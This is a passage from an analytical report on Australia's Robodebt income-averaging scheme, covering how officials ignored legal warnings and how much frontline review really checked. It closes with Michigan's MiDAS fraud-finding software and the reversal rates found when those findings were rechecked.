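| On benefit for all 26 fortnights, and hid earnings of A$500 in 13 of them | A$6,500 | A$2,893.80 | A$1,898.00 |

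The software cannot distinguish the first two people because they have the same yearly income, benefit payments and declarations, yet one is honest and the other owes nearly A$7,000. A phone call to the employer would have told them apart, but Robodebt left out that step. The third person did hide income, and averaging charges them too little.

If the first person's employer had told the tax office exactly when the job began and ended, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights worked and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year, not exact dates. The error would have been worse for the years the scheme examined first, 2010–11 to 2012–13. Newstart recipients could then earn only A$62 a fortnight before their benefit began to fall, and the basic payment was lower, so a wrongly assumed income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have reduced it to zero.

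Human Services analysed averaging in 2014, before the launch, and found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings by the Attorney-General's Department (2023). That figure includes small differences, so it does not mean that 95 per cent of the debts were baseless. A planning document from December 2014 recorded that averaging raised debts by about 13 per cent. Another test, on the 2010–11 data, found a debt in 94 per cent of cases. Averaging tends to find a debt whenever someone moves between work and benefits, which is what the benefit is for, so a high rate of debts did not necessarily mean real savings.

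### The savings and the missing law

The idea came from the branch of Human Services that pursued overpayments. By 2014 its managers were under growing pressure to carry out more reviews, largely because people in government saw benefit compliance as a good source of savings. In March that year, staff proposed sending recipients their tax data with a phone number to call, and applying the data to anyone who did nothing. Jason Ryman, a director in the branch, asked colleagues why they needed "additional verification" for data from a trusted third party.

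Even reliable annual tax data could not show what someone earned in a given fortnight, and the law based entitlements on fortnightly income. Ryman and his manager, Scott Britton, believed that the law already allowed averaging, but the section they relied on permits it only in particular circumstances. Neither was a lawyer, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew then that the plan was unlawful.

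The department's lawyers raised the accuracy of the debts in July 2014. They suggested that letters should mention a possible debt without giving an amount, and Ryman wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Tenille Collins, who worked on the proposal, later testified that the consensus in these discussions was that internal reviews and appeals addressed the risk of wrong debts. The planners were therefore relying on checks that would happen only if the person accused of owing a debt asked for them.

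Officials at Social Services saw the flaw within weeks of hearing about the plan. On 7 November David Mason, who worked on its means-testing policy, wrote that the method "does not accord with legislation" and that debts calculated this way could be wrong. He could not see how an official could validly decide the amount, or how the government could defend it before a tribunal when it had the power to ask employers. The policy advice also warned that the plan could discourage people from appealing, which would weaken the safeguard Human Services was relying on. On 18 December a departmental lawyer gave formal advice in one cautious sentence, saying that averaged debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

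By then Social Services was dropping the idea while Human Services was pursuing it. On 12 November Murray Kimber, a branch manager at Social Services, told colleagues that they would take it "off the table". The same day Mark Withnell, Britton's superior at Human Services, told his superior that the savings would probably approach A$1 billion over four years. Nobody at Social Services passed on the advice before Christmas. Two of its officials told the anti-corruption commission that they had found the proposal laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but they had not told Human Services this.

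Scott Morrison became minister for social services on 23 December and asked for ways to strengthen the integrity of the welfare system. In January 2015, Human Services put averaging at the top of its list, with 866,857 reviews and projected gross savings of A$1.2 billion, more than enough to pay for everything else on the list. Andrew Whitecross, a Social Services manager, strongly advised against averaging. He testified that Withnell seemed "particularly unhappy" at the threat to the savings, and that the savings figure had become "a goal of the process", according to Canberra Daily's *Key robodebt figures front royal commission*.

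In February, Human Services told Morrison in writing that the plan would need a change in the law. On 20 February he approved further work on it, on the basis that the two departments would look into that change. The change would have been difficult because Parliament would have had to rewrite the rules for benefits that people had claimed and received years earlier. The Royal Commission was sure that this would have been opposed.

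By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet submission that did not mention averaging. They wrote that the measure needed no legislation and would not change how the department assessed income. Cabinet's budget committee approved it on 25 March. The anti-corruption commission later found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials during the drafting.

The Royal Commission thought those involved could not have believed that the plan had really changed, mainly because the submission still promised 866,857 reviews and A$1.1 billion in gross savings, almost the same as in February. If officials had dropped averaging and gone back to asking employers, they could not have kept both the number of reviews and the savings.

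The May 2015 budget included the measure in a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching income data. The A$1.1 billion averages about A$1,270 per review, including reviews of people who owed nothing.

### A pilot that six in ten people ignored

Human Services tested the process by hand in May and June 2015, first on 1,000 recipients and then on another 1,600. About 60 per cent did not respond, far more than the budget planning had assumed. At that rate, the department would have only averaged income figures for about 520,000 of the 866,857 people it planned to review. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the Royal Commission calling the pilot result "alarming", because debts raised against people who did not respond would probably be inaccurate.

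The pilot also undermined the department's main defence of averaging. In April 2015 Emma Kate McGuirk, a Human Services official responsible for means testing, had supported the plan on the understanding that recipients could correct the figures first and that averaging would be a last resort. But if most recipients didn't respond, most would have their income averaged. Officials went on calling averaging a last resort through 2016 and 2017.

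Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the department's most senior official, but a November internal email recorded that Withnell had decided not to send it. The Royal Commission suggested that Campbell may have heard the results in person and preferred not to have them in writing, or that Withnell may have kept them from her because of the fear of delivering "bad news" that Britton described in his testimony. It could not tell which was right, but thought neither reflected well on how Campbell ran the department.

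A manual version of the scheme began on 1 July 2015, as planned in the budget, and the use of income averaging grew dramatically from then on. Officers still handled each case, but if the person did not reply, the officer raised the debt from the tax data instead of contacting the employer. The officer's review was close to an empty check, because finding out what the person had earned was no longer part of the job. Colleen Taylor, one of the compliance officers, began warning her superiors in early 2016 that the process left out necessary information.

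### Who saw the file after July 2016

The online system went live on 11 July 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* describes it as automating parts of the process that compliance officers had done by hand. After a limited release to about 1,000 people, Human Services opened the system fully in September, and the number of letters rose to 20,000 a week.

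Whether an official ever saw a file now depended mostly on what the recipient did. If the recipient did not respond, the software averaged their income and raised a debt. Many recipients had moved since claiming benefits or had stopped checking the online account that held the letter, and some first heard of the debt from a debt collector. If recipients logged on and confirmed the employer's yearly figure, as the letter asked, the software also averaged it, without warning them. A careful person might well confirm the figure because it was right for the year. An official did not have to look at the file in either case before the debt took effect.

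An official was more likely to become involved if someone sought help, complained or asked for a review, but the department made officials harder to reach. Drawing on "behavioural insights", it deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online, and it told compliance officers to send recipients to the website. In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink employee alleged that officers could not check the software's results against evidence that the person or employer had already supplied. The department dismissed the claims as incorrect, but within weeks it restored a manual step before averaging.

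Officers would have had many errors to find. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. It also failed to match employers' names, so a café worker who declared wages under the café's trading name could seem to have a second, undeclared job with the company that owned it. Human Services had not properly evaluated either the pilot or the manual programme, and it had put off testing the screens with users until 2017.

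By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to calculate debts for 99,404 people, about five times as many as officers used to review in a year. These people made up 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The pilot had suggested a share nearer 60 per cent. Some of the difference is probably due to people who confirmed their yearly income without realising that the department would then average it.

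The department also announced that about 80 per cent of the letters it had sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate. Both figures are poor measures of accuracy, because a letter that went to an old address and got no reply counted among the 80 per cent. The figure therefore partly measured how many people had failed to answer.

### The numbers that mattered

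According to the Royal Commission, the officials in charge measured success by how many reviews they completed and how much they saved. When a letter went unanswered, the review took almost no staff time, counted as completed and normally ended in a debt. If an officer had rung the employer, the review would have taken longer and might have ended with no debt. The targets therefore favoured unchecked cases without any official having to decide that accuracy was unimportant.

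Karen Harfield, who ran the compliance division from March 2016, testified that by about September she knew averaging was reaching more people than the department had intended. She said senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions, according to The New Daily's *top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022). Britton had described similar pressure earlier on, to get the measure through. Both worked on the scheme, so they had some reason to point to pressure from above, and neither account shows what frontline officers were thinking. But Whitecross, who had opposed the plan from another department, likewise described decisions driven by a savings figure.

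According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Royal Commission's conclusion, the focus on savings and numbers after the online launch meant that "it was never an option to stop". Through 2016, senior managers pressed hard for results and reported unprecedented numbers of reviews to the minister, Alan Tudge. They left staff concerns and the system's faults out of their briefings, so he publicly praised the scheme based on the numbers alone.

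Across successive budgets, the government counted on A$4.772 billion in savings over the life of the scheme. According to the Royal Commission, Robodebt saved A$406 million but, after running costs, left the government about A$565 million worse off. The planners had overestimated the number of debts and their average size. They had also expected the online system to do the work, and when it failed the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

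In December 2016, while newspapers were publishing many accounts of people who had received wrong debts, the government extended the scheme to three more financial years and counted the expected savings towards balancing the budget. The budget figures did not reflect these errors.

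## Australia, 2017–2019: manual steps, labour hire and ignored warnings

Alan Tudge returned from leave in early January 2017 to many news stories about wrong debts. He asked Human Services for a stream of information and ordered several changes. One put a person back into the process by requiring an official to complete a manual step before the department could calculate a debt by averaging.

According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Commission thought Tudge partly wanted a system that worked better, but also wanted to repair its public image and keep scrutiny away from averaging itself. From what he told the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, the Commission concluded that much of his concern was to save face, since he had loudly praised the scheme the year before. Tudge believed that the Cabinet decision bound him to averaging,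 but the Commission found that he could still have investigated the problem and taken it to a more senior minister.

In February 2017 the department renamed the programme and suspended averaging for people who had received a letter but had not finished their review. Averaging resumed in August.

### A person before the average

Most of Robodebt happened after these changes. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government gave the number of reviews in each phase of the scheme. The other figures come from the department's statistics.

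| Phase | Reviews | Letters that ended without a debt | Use of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Compliance Intervention, before 2017 | 220,439 | About 20% (July to December 2016) | 76% of people who had gone through the online system by late January 2017 |
| Employment Income Confirmation, from February 2017 | 681,292 | About 48% | About 52–66% of debts, depending on the year |
| Check and Update Past Income, from October 2018 | 247,459 | – | About 52–66% of debts, depending on the year |

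About four in five reviews took place after the minister had ordered the manual step. The share of letters that ended without a debt more than doubled, probably partly because people could now phone and speak to someone. But for every 100 letters in the second phase, the department still raised about 52 debts, and it used averaging in roughly 27 to 34 of them. At those rates, the 681,292 reviews would have produced roughly 184,000 to 234,000 averaged debts, about twice the number of people with averaged debts when complaints peaked in January 2017. This estimate is rough because the averaging rates are for financial years that only partly overlap with the phase.

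These figures show that an official's involvement did not stop averaging, but not how often an official looked at a file and changed the result. If an official obtained someone's payslips, the case would appear in the statistics as a debt without averaging or as no debt at all, so some of the improvement may be due to officials who really checked. Not all the remaining averaged debts were wrong, since some people have steady wages.

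The Royal Commission found that Tudge had done nothing about the two fundamental complaints, averaging and the burden of proof on the recipient. An officer handling the file of someone who had not replied could see the same yearly tax office figure as the software, and could perhaps confirm that the department had tried to reach the person. The officer could not tell from either what that person had earned in a particular fortnight. The worker from the earlier example, who earned A$26,000 in half a year and then lost the job, would still have received a false debt of nearly A$6,800, this time with an official's approval. For people who did not reply, the manual step could not catch such errors unless the officer also asked the employer.

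### Fifteen reviews a week

After the online system failed, the department needed staff to answer the phone. Renée Leon, who succeeded Kathryn Campbell as its most senior official in September 2017, testified that the government did not want to hire more public servants for this. The department used short-term contracts and, from 2018, labour-hire companies, which supply their own workers to clients. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the short-term employees lacked the expertise to handle the enquiries.

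*Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, an article on YourLifeChoices, a website for older Australians, repeats interviews that six former contract workers gave elsewhere while the scheme was still running. They described how managers measured their work. One said team leaders wanted three finalisations a day and 15 a week, and stressed this daily. Another said the minimum was 15 debts a week. A photograph of an office whiteboard showed how many cases each named employee had closed and how long they took. Staff who fell short went for retraining or, by these accounts, lost their jobs.

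The six workers' accounts differ on whether managers counted finalisations or debts, and the whiteboard's "debt closures" could mean either. If managers counted finalisations, an officer who found that someone owed nothing still got credit for the file and was at a disadvantage only if it took too long, whereas a count of debts gave the officer no credit for cancelling one.

Three files a day is less extreme than it sounds, because a working day of seven and a half hours allows two and a half hours for each, over three times the 45 minutes assumed earlier for a proper check. But officers spent part of the day on calls that finalised nothing, and one said she had 40 seconds between calls. Waiting was probably a bigger problem than working time. An officer who wrote to an employer might wait weeks for an answer, and the file would not count until it came, whereas averaging could close the file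 straight away.

Managers also scored the calls. One officer said she had failed on quality because she was too empathetic and her calls ran too long. If a recipient had received wrong advice, she was supposed to say "I'm sorry that's what you heard", which put the responsibility back on the recipient. When figures did not add up, another officer took them to her team leader, but she believed that colleagues who needed the job would decide a file looked okay and send it off, which closely describes rubber-stamping.

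Hank Jongen, the department's spokesman, denied that staff on income reviews had to finalise a set number each week and that the whiteboard showed debt targets. He described BOOST, the management programme that the workers blamed, as a team-based way of finding and fixing problems, and said the department discussed finalisations because people wanted certainty about the outcome. He said that "performance recovery plans" were unrelated to BOOST and were individual arrangements that labour-hire companies started if their employees did not meet expectations.

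Both accounts could be largely true. A department can have no official quota while team leaders and labour-hire firms enforce one, and Jongen did not say what those firms expected. Six former workers are a small sample, and some had reason to resent their workplace. But the photograph supports their account, and a tally of closed cases on an office wall is what one would expect in a department whose senior officials judged the scheme by completed reviews and savings.

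### What frontline staff saw

Chapter 13 of the Royal Commission's report describes a heavier workload for the department's employees, a cultural shift that put them under pressure, more distress among clients, and falling morale. Some employees thought their training was inadequate. Staff felt they risked making wrong decisions and misinforming clients about their rights. Some felt unequipped to help people who talked about harming themselves, and one reported a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder after hearing suicide attempts over the phone. The department had not consulted frontline staff before the launch. Their union wrote to ministers and executives from early 2017 and got little meaningful response.

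The Commission said it did not assume this evidence was typical of all staff. Employees who suffered or objected were more likely to come forward, so the chapter is better evidence of what could happen in these offices than of how often it happened. It does not state how much time officers had for each file, but it shows that some officials kept making decisions although they feared they were getting them wrong.

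Anonymous submissions add detail, with the same limits. Johnson (2023), in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*, quotes a former employee whose managers told staff to "shut up and just do our job" when they objected to averaging. Another said they were so burnt out that they stopped questioning decisions they knew were wrong. A third said the department reduced a A$10,000 debt to zero in about 55 minutes while a client who had threatened suicide stayed on the phone. If this is accurate, officials could cancel a debt within an hour when they feared the consequences of leaving it in place.

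Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began complaining in early 2016. She wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk, then to her director and assistant director. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that she said officers had to ignore evidence that no debt existed, and that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act".

On 25 January 2017, Campbell emailed all staff that nothing had changed in how the department assessed income or calculated debts, a claim the Royal Commission later found false. Taylor replied that Campbell was being misled and that there had been a "very dramatic change" over the previous 18 months. The Canberra Times reported that Taylor then met senior officials, who assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired in July, convinced that nothing would change.

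Taylor had assumed that the people at the top didn't know. But the Royal Commission found that Campbell had known in 2015 that the Cabinet submission was misleading and stayed silent. Campbell called it an oversight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct, which is a narrower question than whether she should have acted on Taylor's email.

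Luke Baker worked at the next stage, as an authorised review officer from 2014 to 2017. When someone disputed a debt, officers like him were supposed to reassess it from scratch, and Robodebt's planners had counted on these reviews to catch mistakes. Baker told the Royal Commission that the debt team had previously sent an explanation of each debt. Under Robodebt that explanation was missing, and staff had no training in how to review an averaged decision. InDaily's *Centrelink robodebt decisions 'bizarre, magical'* (2023) reports that the way debts arose seemed "bizarre or magical" to him. Without a calculation to check, a reviewer could only compare the result with common sense. Whenever he and his colleagues raised concerns, they were told that the system was "working as intended".

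A second witness, whom the Commission called Ms Smith, had worked at Centrelink for more than 20 years. After helping several distressed customers, she told managers that the department might be generating wrong debts. They gave her a formal caution and barred her from serving customers with debt problems. Any colleague who heard about it would have learned that staff could get into more trouble for reporting an error than for missing one.

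### Lawyers who stopped at a draft

By the time criticism peaked in January 2017, Human Services had never obtained legal advice on averaging as Robodebt used it. Jackson, its acting head while Campbell was away, requested advice on 6 January. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told officials to stop working on the request because she feared that the Ombudsman, who was starting an investigation, might discover that the scheme was unlawful. Later that month her deputy, Malisa Golightly, asked the department's own lawyers for a view and wrote in an email that they should "not scare the horses".

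The in-house lawyers could produce only weak arguments for averaging. Annette Musolino, the chief counsel, never told the executives this in writing or advised them to get an independent opinion. The Commission inferred that she knew Campbell and Golightly did not want that advice. Outside lawyers would probably have said that averaging was unlawful, and executives who ignored a written recommendation to consult them would have had trouble explaining why.

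In 2018 Leon, who had played no part in designing the scheme, asked Musolino more than once if it was lawful. Musolino said it was, because a decision-maker could rely on the best evidence available. But that evidence can still be too weak to prove a debt, especially if the department has chosen not to collect anything better. A frank answer would have raised the question of why Musolino had not given it in 2017. The anti-corruption commission later found no corrupt conduct by Musolino either.

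The Department of Social Services sought outside legal advice but did not act on it. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director, had worried about the legality of averaging since early 2017, but her superiors refused her request for external advice. In July 2018 Allyson Essex, a branch manager who had come to share her doubts, commissioned it. The law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft on 14 August. Lumley compiled a folder with a chronology and every legal opinion on Robodebt, and in December she followed up again.

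The department paid the firm's bill but never had the advice finalised. The Commission thought that Essex must have seen how awkward the advice would be for Campbell, who by then headed Social Services, and that she put off a decision until she left the department. The department's own lawyers followed the usual practice and let the officials who had ordered the advice decide what to do with it. Officials would have had to act on a final opinion or explain why not, but a draft required neither. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that, within three months, agencies finalise any draft advice or record why they had not.

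### Rulings that changed one debt at a time

Anyone who lost an internal review could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn a department's decision. In 2016 and 2017 it set aside some debts based on averaging. On 8 March 2017 it ruled averaging unlawful because it gave too little evidence of a debt.

Human Services did not appeal. Elizabeth Bundy, who was in charge of appeals nationally, accepted at the Royal Commission that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was correct, but she took no steps to work out what the ruling meant for other debts. Musolino received a summary of the case by 18 May, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal. She later accepted that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring such rulings.

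Each ruling cancelled one person's debt. The tribunal had no system for publishing first-instance social security decisions, so the next person with an averaged debt was unlikely to know that someone else had won with the same argument. The department had good reason not to appeal. Debts averaged about A$4,100 per person on the Federal Court's figures, so losing a case cost little, whereas an appeal could have produced a public ruling against all averaged debts. The Commission did not find that Bundy had reasoned this way. It blamed a culture in which officials did not reflect on challenges to the scheme's foundations.

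The argument also reached senior officials by other routes. On 20 July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference of administrative lawyers that averaging was unlawful. A department lawyer in the audience emailed summaries while he was speaking, and Campbell had one by 8.41 that evening. She later said her lawyers had not proposed any action, but the Commission did not accept this as an excuse. In early 2018 Leon read about a tribunal decision by Terry Carney, a law professor, that criticised the scheme. She asked Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino said no, and Leon relied on that answer, which the Commission considered reasonable because she was new to the job.

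Australian officials continued despite rulings against them, whereas Dutch officials who applied the harsh rule could cite the country's highest administrative court, which had approved it for years.

### The Ombudsman and the consultants

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which can investigate federal agencies with or without a complaint, began an inquiry in January 2017 that covered whether Robodebt was lawful. On 16 January its investigators met officials from both departments. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, and the colleagues with her knew about the 2014 legal advice against averaging, but none of them mentioned it.

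Two days later Emma Kate McGuirk, one of those colleagues, asked the lawyer Anne Pulford for a new opinion. Pulford, who had worked on the 2014 advice, wrote that averaged tax data could justify a debt as a last resort. The Royal Commission concluded that Pulford had most likely known this was wrong and that McGuirk had pressured her, but it did not find that McGuirk had dictated the answer.

On 19 February the investigators asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. According to the Commission, Wilson decided to leave the 2014 advice out of the department's reply. But Human Services had separately given the investigators the brief that Scott Morrison signed in February 2015, which said the plan needed a change in the law, so they asked Social Services again. On 1 March Social Services sent both opinions and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the process in response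 to its concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

Investigators asked more than once, but the officials who kept quiet had the most to lose from a frank answer, because they would have had to explain why their department had let the scheme go ahead. The departments kept it running without being sure that it was legal. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, testified that he had doubted the scheme was lawful and could have referred the department to the tribunal. He decided against it because his team was concerned but could not reach a "crisp, contrary view", and he said he would have decided differently had he known what he knew by the time he testified.

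Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, then signed a letter to the Ombudsman saying that the scheme was operating in line with the law. His staff had drafted it, and he did not ask whether the department held any legal advice. The Ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight and printed it as an appendix to the April 2017 report. Both departments cited that report, including Pratt's assurance, as evidence that Robodebt was lawful for the next two years, so Social Services was in effect relying on its own letter. In early 2018 officials told the new minister for human services, Michael Keenan, that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's ability to calculate debts accurately. The Commission said that a close reading of the report would have shown him that it contained no such endorsement.

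The next Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, returned to the question of legality in a draft report in February 2019. Leon asked him to remove that part, arguing that it could influence a court case and that the legal position was "not uncertain". Manthorpe agreed on 13 March. Two weeks later the government's lawyers told Leon's department that the recipient in that case had good prospects of success. Leon did not correct what she had told Manthorpe, and the final report did not discuss legality.

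In January 2017, Campbell approached the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to help fix the scheme. PwC staff worked on a report from February until early June and understood it to be what the department was paying for. It was almost finished when the department decided not to take it, and PwC never delivered it. The Royal Commission concluded that this was Campbell's decision. It inferred from the circumstances that she made it because the report's detail on the scheme's faults would have damaged the department's reputation and her own. PwC had little reason to insist on delivering a critical report to a client that might hire it again.

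The tax office also had doubts about how Human Services was using its data. In July 2017 one of its senior directors asked Human Services for an assurance on this and an urgent discussion within about a week. If that did not happen, he asked it to "cease and desist" from using the data until he had the assurance. The data-matching continued. Tax officials commit an offence if they disclose a taxpayer's information without a lawful purpose, so an official who learned exactly what Human Services was doing might have had to stop supplying the data. The Commonwealth argued that the tax office did not need to know precisely how the data would be used. The Commission doubted this argument.

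### Workload or culture

Workload affected frontline staff. From 2017 the department carried out more than four times as many reviews as before, the people answering the phones were often new and insecurely employed, and averaging let staff close files. But lack of time alone does not explain why averaging persisted. The department hired more people, yet more than half of its debts still involved averaging, because the extra staff had no duty to get better evidence from employers. Doubling the number of officers under the same rules would have shortened call waiting times without making the debts more reliable.

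Caseload pressure also explains little of what happened higher up. Pratt had one letter to sign and Essex had one draft to pass on. The Royal Commission found that many officials were frantically busy in early 2017, but some of that work was a communications plan to shut down media criticism, with talking points that nobody checked for accuracy. The people at the top had time to deal with Robodebt and spent much of it defending the scheme.

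The official explanation tends to emphasise culture. The Commission suggested that Leon was slow to pass on bad news in 2019 partly because departments discouraged it. A public service taskforce found in 2024 that some officials had "lost their way" in their "dogged pursuit" of a government priority, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants 'lost their way' and broke rules* (2024). AAP reports that officials claimed to have behaved ethically because they had followed the rules, when they should have asked whether the policy was sound and fair. Andrew Podger, a former public service commissioner, argued in a report for the Royal Commission that the public service had become too responsive to the government. In The Canberra Times, he blamed senior officials' failure to give frank advice on their insecure jobs. Department heads once had permanent posts but now serve five-year terms,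 which makes it riskier to tell a minister that a favourite scheme is illegal.

Taylor, Lumley and Smith worked in the same departments and spoke up, so culture can't be the whole reason that others kept quiet, although it affected what happened to the three afterwards. A better predictor seems to be whether someone had already vouched for the scheme or answered to someone who had. Wilson had let the 2015 proposal go through, Musolino had stayed silent in 2017, and Campbell had run the department from the start, so each new question about legality was also a question about their earlier conduct. Lumley and Taylor had approved nothing, so they had no earlier decisions to defend. Leon fits less neatly because she inherited the scheme, but by March 2019 she too had assured the Ombudsman that it was lawful.

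On this reading, heavy caseloads and targets help to explain why frontline officials missed errors or passed them on, and earlier assurances explain why senior officials ignored the errors that others had found. The caseloads, targets and assurances can all be traced to the promised savings, which neither group had the power to give up.

### The end of averaging

On 4 February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Five days later the department recalculated it. The Royal Commission thought the Commonwealth was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. The Commonwealth took the same approach when Deanna Amato brought a second case in June.

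The government's lawyers had advised on 27 March that Masterton had good prospects, and that the department should get a senior opinion, possibly from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's top legal advisers, before deciding what to do about the whole scheme. Officials took five months to prepare and send the request, and the government kept issuing debts in the meantime. Stuart Robert, by then the responsible minister, defended the debts' accuracy in interviews with statistics that the Commission found he knew could not be right. He said that Cabinet solidarity obliged ministers to defend government programmes, but the Commission responded that this did not oblige them to make false statements.

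In an opinion delivered on 24 September, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not, without further evidence, show that someone had received too much benefit. David Mason had made much the same objection at Social Services in November 2014. On 11 October another barrister advised that the government had no properly arguable defence against Amato.

Leon received the Solicitor-General's opinion the day it arrived, but Robert did not learn of it until 29 October, and Social Services, the department responsible for the law, got it on 7 November. The next day Robert told Leon to stop using the tax data to raise debts. She testified that she had recommended an apology and that he had replied, "We absolutely will not be doing that, we will double down." The Commission thought he probably did say "double down", and took it to mean that the government would look for other ways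 to recover debts and not admit a mistake.

On 19 November 2019 Robert announced that the department would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. Lawyers for the recipients filed their class action the same day, and the government closed the scheme altogether on 30 June 2020.

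## How often officials overrule automated outputs, 2013–2026

The inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch affair relied on documents and testimony, which provide little evidence of how often frontline officials changed automated determinations. In Australia, averaging still accounted for 52 to 66 per cent of debts after officials returned to the process, but nobody knows how many files those officials corrected. Better numbers come from Michigan, which rechecked more than 60,000 fraud findings after turning off the software that produced them.

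### Guilty by default

In 2012, a year before it installed the software, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency laid off 432 employees, 177 of them temporary, and kept about 800. Wyant (2012), in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*, put the saving at US$35 million a year. The state said that federal funding had fallen because caseloads had halved since 2009, according to WNMU-FM's *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012). If so, the remaining staff may have had no more work each than during the recession, so the layoffs alone don't prove that they were overloaded. But in August 2012, before the permanent staff left, the agency answered fewer than one in ten of more than a million calls.

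The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013 and cost US$47 million, according to Bridge Michigan. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how it worked in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The agency wanted the software to decide as much of each claim as possible. When MiDAS flagged a claim as possible fraud, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and then followed a logic tree, a chain of if-then rules. Certain answers, or a failure to answer, led to a finding of fraud. If the claimant did not protest within 30 days, the finding became final, and the agency could refuse new benefits, take part of the person's wages or intercept their tax refund.

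Fraud means deliberately misleading the agency, and failing to reply to its messages is poor evidence of that. All four people in the appeals court case had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS flagged them, so they had little reason to check for messages. MiDAS's penalties were also much heavier than Robodebt's 10 per cent. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, puts them at 400 per cent, which would turn a US$1,000 overpayment into a demand for US$5,000.

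The agency averaged income, as Australia did, but over the 13 weeks of a quarter, because employers reported wages quarterly. Someone who lost a job partway through a quarter could therefore seem to have worked while receiving benefits.

The agency had money at stake. Every quarter the federal government paid states extra according to how busy their unemployment offices were. FOX 17's *Is the UIA raking in millions of federal dollars it doesn’t deserve?* (2015) reported that Michigan received US$10.9 million of the US$29 million paid to all 50 states in early 2015. SBAM, the state's small business association, reported that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from US$3.1 million to US$102.5 million in four years. This doesn't prove that anyone designed MiDAS to raise revenue, but the agency collected no penalty when an official cleared a claimant.

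The agency's spokesman said in WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* that nothing was wrong with the system, that employers had supplied inaccurate data, and that federal deadlines meant the agency could not wait forever to decide a case. The deadlines were real, but they don't explain why the agency defaulted to finding fraud. An official who ran out of time could have recorded an overpayment and left the question of intent open.

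### 93, 85 and 44 per cent

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93 per cent of the time, comes from a partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016. According to Michigan Building Trades, a union body, the state had rechecked 22,427 of 53,633 fraud cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of those rechecked. The completed review contradicts two of Gilman's claims, that the 93 per cent applies to all of the accusations and that MiDAS made them without any human involvement.

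That review covered findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. The results below come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), with case counts calculated from the percentages.

| Who made the finding | Findings rechecked | Reversed | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% (about 34,170) | about 6,030 |
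| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% (about 9,940) | about 12,650 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% (about 44,100) | about 18,680 |

If the first batch came entirely from the computer-only group, the agency reversed only about 74 per cent of the rest of that group. The early cases were therefore probably worse than average.

The two groups differed from the start, so the gap between 85 and 44 per cent cannot simply be read as the effect of having a person involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the second group as cases with staff involvement and contact with the claimant. People who never answered would have tended to stay in the first group, where failing to answer was treated as guilt. The review would have produced the same percentages if investigators had signed everything unread,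 provided that 56 per cent of the people whose cases reached them had committed fraud, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

The 44 per cent error rate may also greatly understate how well the investigators did. The review included only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out everyone an investigator cleared. If investigators received 50,000 cases and rightly cleared 27,411, they caught 73 per cent of the software's errors. If they received 23,000 and rightly cleared 411, they caught 4 per cent. Either way, 22,589 fraud findings remain, 44 per cent of them wrong. That figure covers only errors that investigators missed, so calculating an override rate would also require the number of people they cleared.

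Some people still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. The review also left out 4,955 cases that people had already appealed, and those people may have had the strongest evidence. The agency's count of cases with staff involvement fell from roughly 28,000 in May 2017 to 22,589 in August, although the total had grown.

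Investigators had handled nearly 10,000 findings that the agency later reversed. An interim count in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) helps to explain why. By May the agency had rechecked 14,454 findings with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the original decision had relied on averaging quarterly wages, a method the US Department of Labor later disallowed. So about a third of the staff-involved findings rechecked by then were reversed because of averaging. In those cases the officials had used the same misleading number as the software, and their review did not guard against the error.

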